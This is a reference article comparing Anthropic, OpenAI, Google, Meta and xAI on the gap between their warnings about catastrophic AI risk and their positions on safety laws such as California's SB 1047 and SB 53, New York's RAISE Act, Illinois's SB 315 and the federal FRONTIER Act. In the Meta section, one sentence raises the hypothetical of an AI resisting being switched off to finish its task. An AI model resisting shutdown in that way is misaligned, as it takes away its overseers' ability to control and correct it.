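# What differences among AI companies show about the gap between their risk beliefs and their policy positions

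## What the gap is, and how comparing companies can test explanations of it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This comparison covers five American ones: Anthropic, the maker of Claude; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The heads of several of them have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, which here means mass deaths, very large damage or loss of human control over the technology. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have drafted laws to address that danger. Some of the companies whose leaders gave the warnings then worked to defeat or weaken the drafts.

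A company has a belief-policy gap when it says that AI may cause a catastrophe, resists binding rules aimed at that risk, and backs no binding alternative of similar strength. Observers have offered many explanations for the gap, from investors' demands to dishonesty, and most of them fit any single company about equally well. Comparing companies can help test these explanations. The five companies differ in who owns them, where their money comes from, what their leaders say about the risk, and which laws they have fought, so an explanation that fits one company may not fit another.

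### When opposition to a law counts

A company that fears a catastrophe may still have good reason to oppose a safety bill, since the bill may be badly drafted. Its opposition shows a gap only if it doesn't support a substitute that would bind it. A substitute counts if it carries penalties, addresses catastrophic risk (a law on deepfakes does not), places comparably demanding duties on the same developers, and exists as a text or at least as a proposal that names the duties. A general call for "federal leadership" does not count because it names no duties.

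A September 2026 statement by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer is a borderline case. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules tied to what models can do, and promised continued support for state legislation until Congress acts. Support for actual state bills would cancel out opposition to a state bill, but the call for national rules would not, because it has no bill attached.

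A company's support for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, also has to be judged by what the federal law would require. If its duties are as heavy as the state ones, a company that backs it is only asking for the federal government to regulate instead of the states. If it removes the state duties and puts little in their place, backing it counts as opposing regulation.

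Why companies build a technology they fear is a separate question from why they lobby as they do, but people often confuse the two. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of broken promises from the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California, and a few lines later contrasts its assurance that it would not advance the state of the art with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted Max Tegmark, chair of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, complaining that companies acknowledge great risks and "continue racing" anyway. Only the lobbying bears on the gap, because a company's decision to build the technology does not settle which laws it should support. A company that expects its rivals to build dangerous systems regardless may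 decide to build them too, and the same expectation gives it a reason to want a law that slows everybody down.

The following table uses a scoring rule devised for this reference. The rule is coarse because there isn't enough evidence to support a finer one.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Belief 2 | The chief executive and the company's own publications both say AI could cause a catastrophe |
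| Belief 1 | Only some leaders say so, or the company says so rarely or with heavy qualification |
| Belief 0 | The company plays the risk down, or says nothing about it |
| Policy +1 | The company backs a binding rule aimed at catastrophic risk |
| Policy 0 | It stays silent or neutral, or opposes one rule while backing a substitute of similar strength |
| Policy −1 | It opposes or works to weaken such a rule and backs no such substitute |

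A company whose opposition reaches legislators only through a trade association also scores −1 on policy, with a note that the evidence is indirect. The gap equals the company's belief score if it opposes binding rules, and zero otherwise. As a formula, the gap is B × max(0, −P), where B is the belief score and P is the policy score.

Subtracting P from B might seem more natural, but it gives silly results. A company that dismisses the risk and fights the law would score 0 − (−1) = 1. So would a company that warns loudly and backs the law, at 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplication gives both of them zero, which is right, because both act in line with what they say. Meta in 2024 is the obvious case of low belief with opposition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, records that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called deception by AI systems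 one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", that its president of global affairs framed the topic as a "moral panic", and that the company lobbied against California's main safety bill of that year. Nothing there needs reconciling. (Zuckerberg did grant that worries about bioweapons make sense, so a strict coder could argue for a belief score of 1, and Meta would then have a small gap.)

The rule measures inconsistency, so a gap of zero doesn't mean a company is acting well. A company could reduce its gap to zero just by no longer mentioning the danger.

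### Who signed the extinction statement, and how trackers code the companies

The best-known piece of evidence on belief is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, which called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

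Top leaders from three of the five companies signed the statement. Anthropic's signatories included Dario Amodei and its president, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's included its chief executive, Sam Altman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Google DeepMind's included its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, also signed. The fifty names at the head of the published list do not include Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, or anyone from Meta. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement, noted Meta's absence at the time.

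James Manyika, a senior vice-president of the parent company, signed along with people from Google's laboratory, so the signatures do not separate the laboratory from the rest of Google.

People often overstate what the signatures show. They belong to individuals, not companies, they date from a single week, and the sentence does not mention regulation. A signatory who later fought a safety law therefore did not break a promise. But the list does show that in 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were willing to sign a sentence about AI and extinction, which is enough for a belief score of at least 1.

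For later years, the fullest public record comes from the Future of Life Institute. One of its indicators tracks what companies and their leaders say about catastrophic risk, and another tracks what they do about safety legislation. The following table condenses the institute's November 2025 coding of statements about risk and positions on laws. SB 1047 was a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53 is the lighter transparency law that followed in 2025.

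| Company | Talk of extreme risk | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Preemption of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular and proactive | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Opposed, though it prefers federal rules |
| OpenAI | Sometimes; Altman more optimistic over time | Opposed | No public stance | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Laboratory's leaders often, Google's leaders not | Opposed | Opposed by a trade group | Wanted federal leadership on several issues |
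| Meta | Rare | Lobbied against it | No public stance | Supported |
| xAI | Musk often, the company not | Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

Several entries are less certain than they look because they depend heavily on the coder's judgment. In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute still lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, yet the summary of the reviewers' comments in the same document describes the company as opposing it. The disagreement seems to come from a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to "harmonize" with federal and global frameworks instead of adding requirements of the state's own. A coder can file that letter under preemption or read it as opposition to SB 53, which was then still before the legislature, though the second reading is more natural.

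Google's SB 53 entry relies on TechNet, a trade group with many other members. Similarly, in the 2026 entries on Illinois's SB 315, one association's letter of opposition counts against both Google and Meta. xAI's row is mostly empty. According to the index, rhetoric and conduct diverge at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but xAI's divergence is largely silence, which scores zero under the rule above.

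The letter grades help even less. Seven outside experts grade whole domains without fixed weights, and the two relevant indicators share a domain with eight others, including whether a company discloses its system prompts. Anthropic's B+ and xAI's D in that domain therefore don't measure either company's gap. The institute also has a stake in the matter, because one of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute sponsored. The institute acknowledges that it relies on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker that the index draws on for its account of safety research, was last updated in September 2025, so it covers none of 2026, when several positions changed.

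A more basic problem with every belief score is that outsiders can observe only what companies and their leaders say. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched annual reports and other public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of a race that sacrifices safety. *Unmitigated?* warns that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it as a formality, and the sample leaves out unlisted developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, the industry's annual reports give little indication that some of its leaders talk about extinction. For that reason, the scoring rule considers chief executives'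 statements and company publications together.

### Seven explanations and what each predicts

An explanation of the gap is worth testing only if it says where the gap should be missing as well as where it should appear. The seven candidates are:

1. Investor pressure: companies that live on outside money oppose costly rules because their investors do, whatever their leaders believe about the danger. Gaps should appear at companies that are raising capital, on laws that threaten cost or delay (liability, audits, testing before release), and should widen before funding rounds and stock-market listings.
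2. Regulation is premature: the company thinks the danger is real but still ahead, and that nobody yet knows which rules would reduce it. Every company with this view should resist detailed mandates early on, accept disclosure rules sooner, and come round to stricter laws as evidence of danger builds up.
3. Disagreement over instruments: the company wants binding rules but thinks a particular bill uses the wrong tool, such as liability where it prefers disclosure, or state law where it prefers federal law. Its position should follow the content of bills whatever the date or the state of its finances, and it should back a bill that drops the feature it objected to.
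4. Collective action: the company would accept a burden that its rivals also carry, and refuses to carry it alone. It should support strict rules that reach every competitor, resist rules that reach only some, and hedge its own voluntary pledges, most of all when the race is close.
5. Organizational separation: the people who warn and the people who lobby work in different parts of the company and answer to different bosses. Gaps should appear where a laboratory belongs to a larger parent, on laws that touch the parent's other businesses, and from an acquisition or reorganization onward.
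6. Motivated reasoning: people whose money and standing depend on fast development come to believe, sincerely, the arguments that favour it. At companies with much to lose, talk of danger should shrink as the stake grows, and the objections should change from bill to bill while the conclusion stays put.
7. Insincere risk talk: executives do not believe their own warnings and use them to advertise powerful products, put off regulation or keep smaller rivals out. The warnings should be loudest at companies that gain money or attention from them, fade when legislators draft real obligations, and come with support only for laws that hurt competitors more.

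The main difficulty is that these explanations often predict the same behaviour. Someone can sincerely say "not yet" because they judge regulation premature or because of motivated reasoning. We can tell the two apart only if a company names in advance the evidence that would change its mind. If that evidence arrives and the company then backs a law, it probably meant its argument that regulation was premature. If it demands stronger evidence instead, motivated reasoning looks more likely.

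Disagreement over policy instruments is just as hard to separate from collective action problems. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued that states could pass laws that mirror one another, creating a de facto national standard and sparing developers a patchwork of rules. A company would make this argument if it objected to the cost of complying with different rules in each state, but also if it wanted its rivals bound by the same duties. A company's response to a strict law with national reach would help distinguish these motives. A company held back only by collective action should welcome the law, while one that mainly dislikes the patchwork might be satisfied with a uniform rule that demands very little. A large state's law that covers every developer doing business there already comes close to binding all rivals at once, so collective action is a weaker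 excuse for opposing such a law than it first appears.

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* has already tested the insincerity explanation by comparing companies. It collected what the heads of the largest technology companies say about extinction, on the reasoning that if such talk served the industry, most of them would join in. Most instead play down the risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals humans across the board, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Among serving heads of such companies, only Musk called AI an existential risk outright. This is good evidence against an industry-wide campaign, but weaker evidence against the narrower charge that young laboratories short of money and attention gained from frightening talk in a way that Microsoft never needed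 to. Obsolete also found that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. Investor pressure, motivated reasoning, or an honest change of mind could each explain that.

Support for a law does not prove sincerity either. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe regulatory capture, in which an industry uses regulation to serve private interests at the public's expense. A company can do this by backing a law. So for each endorsement, it also matters whether the law burdens the company at all, and whether it burdens rivals more.

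### Testing explanations on five companies

The oldest tool for such comparisons is the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* in 1843. It compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it does not, when the two are alike in every respect but one. That difference is then the cause, or an indispensable part of it. Among the five companies, Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to such a pair. Both are laboratories that raise money from outside investors, both have chief executives who signed the 2023 statement, and they took different sides on SB 1047 and on preemption. But they also differ in their founders, legal structure, particular investors and products, so comparing them can rule out some explanations but cannot show which of the rest is correct. Mill thought the method would not work on whole societies because no two are alike in all respects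 but one, and the same is largely true of companies.

Political scientists therefore add tests that use evidence from within a single case, including two that Stephen Van Evera named the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, though passing proves little. Organizational separation, for instance, requires that the people who warn and the people who lobby work in different units. If the same executive writes the essays on catastrophe and approves the lobbying letters, the explanation fails for that company. If the two groups do work separately, the explanation remains possible but unproven, since large companies separate their departments for many reasons. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but an explanation can survive without passing it. An internal memo that told lobbyists to oppose an audit rule because a lead investor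 had threatened to pull out would come close to proving investor pressure in that instance. Failing to find such a memo would show very little, because companies seldom publish them.

Most real evidence falls between these extremes, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. Take the claim that investor pressure decides what capital-raising companies say about safety laws. All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader starts by giving the claim a 50% chance. Then a company in the middle of a funding round endorses a law that its own investors oppose. If the claim is true, that should happen rarely, say with probability 0.1. If something else decides such matters, say 0.4. Then:

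P(claim | endorsement) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

The reader's estimate should drop from 50% to 20%, but this result depends almost entirely on the 0.1. If complying with the law cost little and investors objected only mildly, 0.3 would be fairer, and the answer would become 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%. An endorsement is evidence against investor pressure only to the extent that it hurt the company's standing with its investors.

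Opposition is weaker evidence. Suppose a second company under the same pressure opposes the law. The probability of this is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if the alternative is true, since companies that find the law premature or badly designed would also oppose it. Because both explanations make opposition likely, the reader's probability for the claim rises only from 20% to 27%.

Having only five companies is also a limitation. We can describe each company by four yes-or-no attributes: whether it raises outside capital, whether one person controls it, whether it belongs to a parent with other businesses, and whether it releases open weights (a model's trained parameters, for anyone to download). These attributes make 16 possible combinations, and five companies can fill at most five, leaving at least eleven empty. Even a careful comparison can't show how a company with one of the missing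 combinations would behave, or whether outside capital matters only in companies without a controlling owner.

Chance makes this worse. An attribute assigned to five companies by coin toss has a one in sixteen chance of matching the gap perfectly, meaning that it is present in every company with a gap and absent from the rest, or the reverse. An analyst who tries twenty unrelated attributes should therefore expect to find one that fits, and will probably have a plausible explanation for it. Analysts can guard against this by fixing their predictions before looking at the record, and by using each explanation to make predictions about laws and dates as well as companies.

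Dates also make it possible to divide each company's record into firm-periods, stretches of time in which its beliefs and policy positions stay roughly constant. Altman asked senators for federal licensing and outside audits in 2023, and told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", as the Future of Life Institute records. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026. An average of these positions would not describe OpenAI at any of those times. If each of the five companies yields three firm-periods, there are fifteen cases instead of five. Comparisons within one company also come closer to what Mill wanted, since much of its history and many of its people carry over from one period to the next.

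The fifteen firm-periods are not independent observations. Once a company has endorsed one law, endorsing the next is easier because it can use the same staff and much the same letter. In the invented example, a second endorsement by the same company would lower the reader's probability for the investor-pressure explanation from 20% to 6% if it were independent of the first. If the first endorsement made the second likely, with a probability of, say, 0.8 under investor pressure and 0.9 otherwise, the reader's probability would fall only to 18%. The companies also watch one another, share trade associations and live through the same elections and accidents, so a shift at all five in the same month suggests a common cause. A shift at only one suggests a cause inside that company.

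Because a firm-period begins when a company's beliefs or positions change, an analyst can always find some event near that date to blame for the change. A new investor, a reorganization or a change of leadership is a possible cause only if it came before the change in position, and the case for it is stronger if the same kind of event moved another company in the same direction.

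## The laws and proposals on which the companies took sides

A developer gives up little by supporting a safety law that requires documents it already publishes. It gives up more if outsiders can inspect its models, and most if an official or a court can stop a release. California's 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, was near the top of that scale. California and New York settled for requiring disclosure in 2025, and the state bills of 2026 added outside checks. Meanwhile, the federal government tried to override the state laws, at first without offering a replacement.

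Most of the American measures cover only models that take more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations to train. Most also define a catastrophe in similar terms, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

### SB 1047, California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. From 2026, the developer would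 also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS of nine frontier AI measures, notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. The shutdown rule went well beyond anything negotiators discussed for the EU's AI Act, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it.

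The bill required developers to take reasonable care, so after a disaster a court could decide whether a company's precautions had been good enough. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

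Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. He also commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency.

### The disclosure laws of California and New York

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" in its official analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. Because the law sets no standard for the plan, a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal duties than one that promises little.

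Some of the remaining duties go beyond publishing documents:

- The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally, by default every three months.
- It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
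- Employees who work on these risks get legal protection when they report dangers or violations.

The legislature weakened the bill in its last months to meet opponents' concerns. It dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For any company above that threshold, the new maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

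New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version close to SB 53, which lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The first draft also required audits, which met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. The signed text only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. RAISE is stricter than SB 53 on reporting, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents, but unlike SB 53 it does not protect whistleblowers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

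CSIS describes the laws that passed as modest and says they mirror what the industry already does. Endorsing SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence of a company's willingness to accept binding rules than endorsing SB 1047 would have been. A company that opposed SB 53 also can't easily attribute its opposition to the cost of compliance.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act and show its compliance by other means, so signing adds less to a company's obligations than it might seem. The code has three chapters, and a company can sign some without the others.

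The transparency and copyright chapters cover issues other than catastrophic risk. The first requires developers to document how they built a model, what kinds of data they used and how much energy it took, for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. The second requires a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting machine-readable notices from website owners who don't want their content collected as training data.

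The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the one that matters for the gap between companies' risk beliefs and their policy positions. It applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

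Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start of that power.

### Illinois and Massachusetts: from disclosure to outside checks

Illinois legislators considered two very different bills in 2026. SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, if they published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims can normally sue a company for carelessness, and SB 3444 would have removed that right in these cases. A company that supported the bill was asking for protection in exchange for publishing documents, so its support doesn't count as backing a binding rule.

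Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 in May, according to Shaw Local, an Illinois news site. It copies the California and New York model for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and adds mandatory outside audits. In committee, the senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Amendments then specified who may audit and what the audit must include, moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, and clarified that the bill creates no civil liability.

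The audits are annual. According to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, an auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. A company with weak guidelines could pass every audit by following them and making those disclosures.

The Massachusetts Senate's proposal addresses that weakness by requiring independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of each leading developer's frontier models at least every 120 days, whatever the developer's guidelines say. It also keeps an annual compliance review. The evaluators' findings would be public, though the state could not use them to halt development. No other state has such a requirement, and an earlier Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, had left outside audits optional.

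The Senate passed the proposal just after midnight on July 24, 2026, as part of a $575.4 million economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The governor's version of the bill had not included the proposal. Formal sessions used to end on July 31, but Healy (2026) reported in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let legislators vote later on bills the two chambers are still negotiating. On August 20, Ryan reported that the House and the governor still had to agree.

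### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in a large budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal safety requirements, so it would have left developers with neither state nor federal rules on catastrophic risk. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order did not repeal any state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to repeal them.

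The pressure had some effect in Colorado, whose AI law dealt mainly with discrimination. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the state replaced the law with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

By mid-2026 the administration had also become more worried about the most capable models, but its response remained voluntary. An order in June let companies give the government access to models before release. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) reported it as a promise of self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police"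 AI development*. The accord has no legal force, so under the scoring rule signing it does not count as backing a binding rule. All five companies in this comparison signed it, so signing it does not distinguish them.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its duties grow with the size of the developer:

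- Every developer above the 10^26 threshold must publish a report on each new model and disclose safety incidents.
- Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo an annual audit.
- Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period, must also retain a licensed verification organization with access to unredacted records at any time.

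The verifier judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an acceptable level as one at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. A model with large enough expected benefits could therefore pass despite a considerable risk. To discourage lenient verdicts, the bill takes away a verifier's license if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

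The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The developer could contest either order. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per day for breaches of the ordinary duties.

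Officials may raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods make it possible to build dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover them. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

As introduced in July, the act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That would block the Massachusetts evaluations, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. But the act's own duties are heavier in most respects than those in the state laws, so backing it differs from backing the moratorium.

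On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a rewrite that turns the ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. A developer would accept more obligations by supporting the rewrite than by supporting the original, because it would have to meet any stricter state requirements as well as the federal ones. Endorsements made before November 19 were for the original version, which would override stricter state laws.

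In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, discussed a bill that could go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' account of the draft, which would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators published no text. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

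Democrats won that election, and Wiener won a House seat. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities that begin in January 2027 at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House, so a strict law still needs Republican support. Unless H.R. 9925 passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

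### The measures compared

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and a model that needed $1 billion of computing power to train. Its maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million under SB 53, $100 million under SB 1047 and $300 million under the EU's AI Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary violation that lasted a year could cost it $365 million. A delayed release could cost it more than a fine. The table lists the measures roughly from least to most burdensome for a developer.

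| Measure | Core duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | None for developers; blocks state AI laws | None for developers | Senate removed it 99 to 1, July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | None for developers; federal challenges to state AI laws | States risk lawsuits and lost broadband funds | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety reports in return for a liability shield | Loss of the shield | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
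| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None | Signed September 2026; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual compliance audits | Creates no civil liability | Enacted 2026; takes effect 2028 |
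| EU code, safety chapter | Assess and limit systemic risks; outside evaluation with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Independent risk evaluations every 120 days | Public findings; no power to halt development | Passed the Senate in July; House and governor had not agreed by August 20 |
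| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, annual audits | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, licensed verifiers, emergency suspension of models | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not passed; rewrite under way |
| Senate draft | Duty to design against catastrophe; government may block releases | Not public | Talks stalled in September; no text |

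## Meta: a company that plays down catastrophic risk and opposes regulation

Meta has resisted most of the binding safety laws proposed since 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks other developers exaggerate the danger those laws address. The company's beliefs and lobbying therefore roughly match, which makes it a useful baseline for the other four. But Meta's own safety documents describe AI catastrophes in some detail, and the company may have adopted its relaxed view of the risk because it benefits from light regulation.

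### What Meta's leaders say about the danger

Zuckerberg was already dismissing such fears in 2017, before Meta had its chatbots. He said he did not understand people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI, and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, who founded the company's AI research laboratory in 2013 and left in late 2025, gave a reason to doubt those scenarios in a 2019 essay for Scientific American. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate with it, because animals got that drive from evolution and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. Researchers who fear losing control of AI reply that a machine without such a drive could still resist being switched off in order to finish its task.

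By 2024 Zuckerberg was also arguing that open-source AI is safer than closed AI. According to Time, he reasoned that outsiders can inspect open models and find their faults, and that governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to police anyone who misuses them. But he has said on a podcast that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model (Fortune, 2025).

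In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, was "now in sight", according to VentureBeat. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* questioned whether he meant the same thing by the word as his rivals, since they talk about curing cancer or colonizing Mars and he talked about smart glasses. If he expects only a very good personal assistant, he has less reason to fear it than people who expect a machine that outthinks humanity.

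Zuckerberg's fullest account of his views is *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay from August 2026. In it, he wrote that it was surprising that many developers' talk was "so filled with doom", and that he didn't understand why anyone who believed it would rush to build the technology. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies or governments end up controlling AI. In the interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were raising.

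He argues for this with thought experiments. If one person has a superintelligent lawyer, the courts become unfair, but if everybody has one, they become fairer. If one person has a superhuman hacking system, they could break into anything, but if everyone has one, everyone's defenses improve. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, pointed out in its analysis of the essay that he skips the case in between, where nearly everyone has access but some have far more than others. The argument also works only if defense keeps up with attack. That is plausible for software, which a defender can often patch quickly, but much less plausible for biological weapons, because giving people the ability to design a virus does not give them a vaccine against it.

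Zuckerberg does treat biological and chemical risks separately. He asked for "additional humility" about them because there are few historical precedents, and said developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge. He did not say what would count as such an example or who would decide. Waiting for examples works for harms that start small, but the first engineered pandemic could already be catastrophic.

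Platformer objected that the essay turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg did write that humanity must keep control of superintelligence. He proposed that Meta and like-minded companies do this by devoting most of their computing power to people's own goals and only a limited share to AI that improves itself. He didn't say how large that share would be or how anyone could check it.

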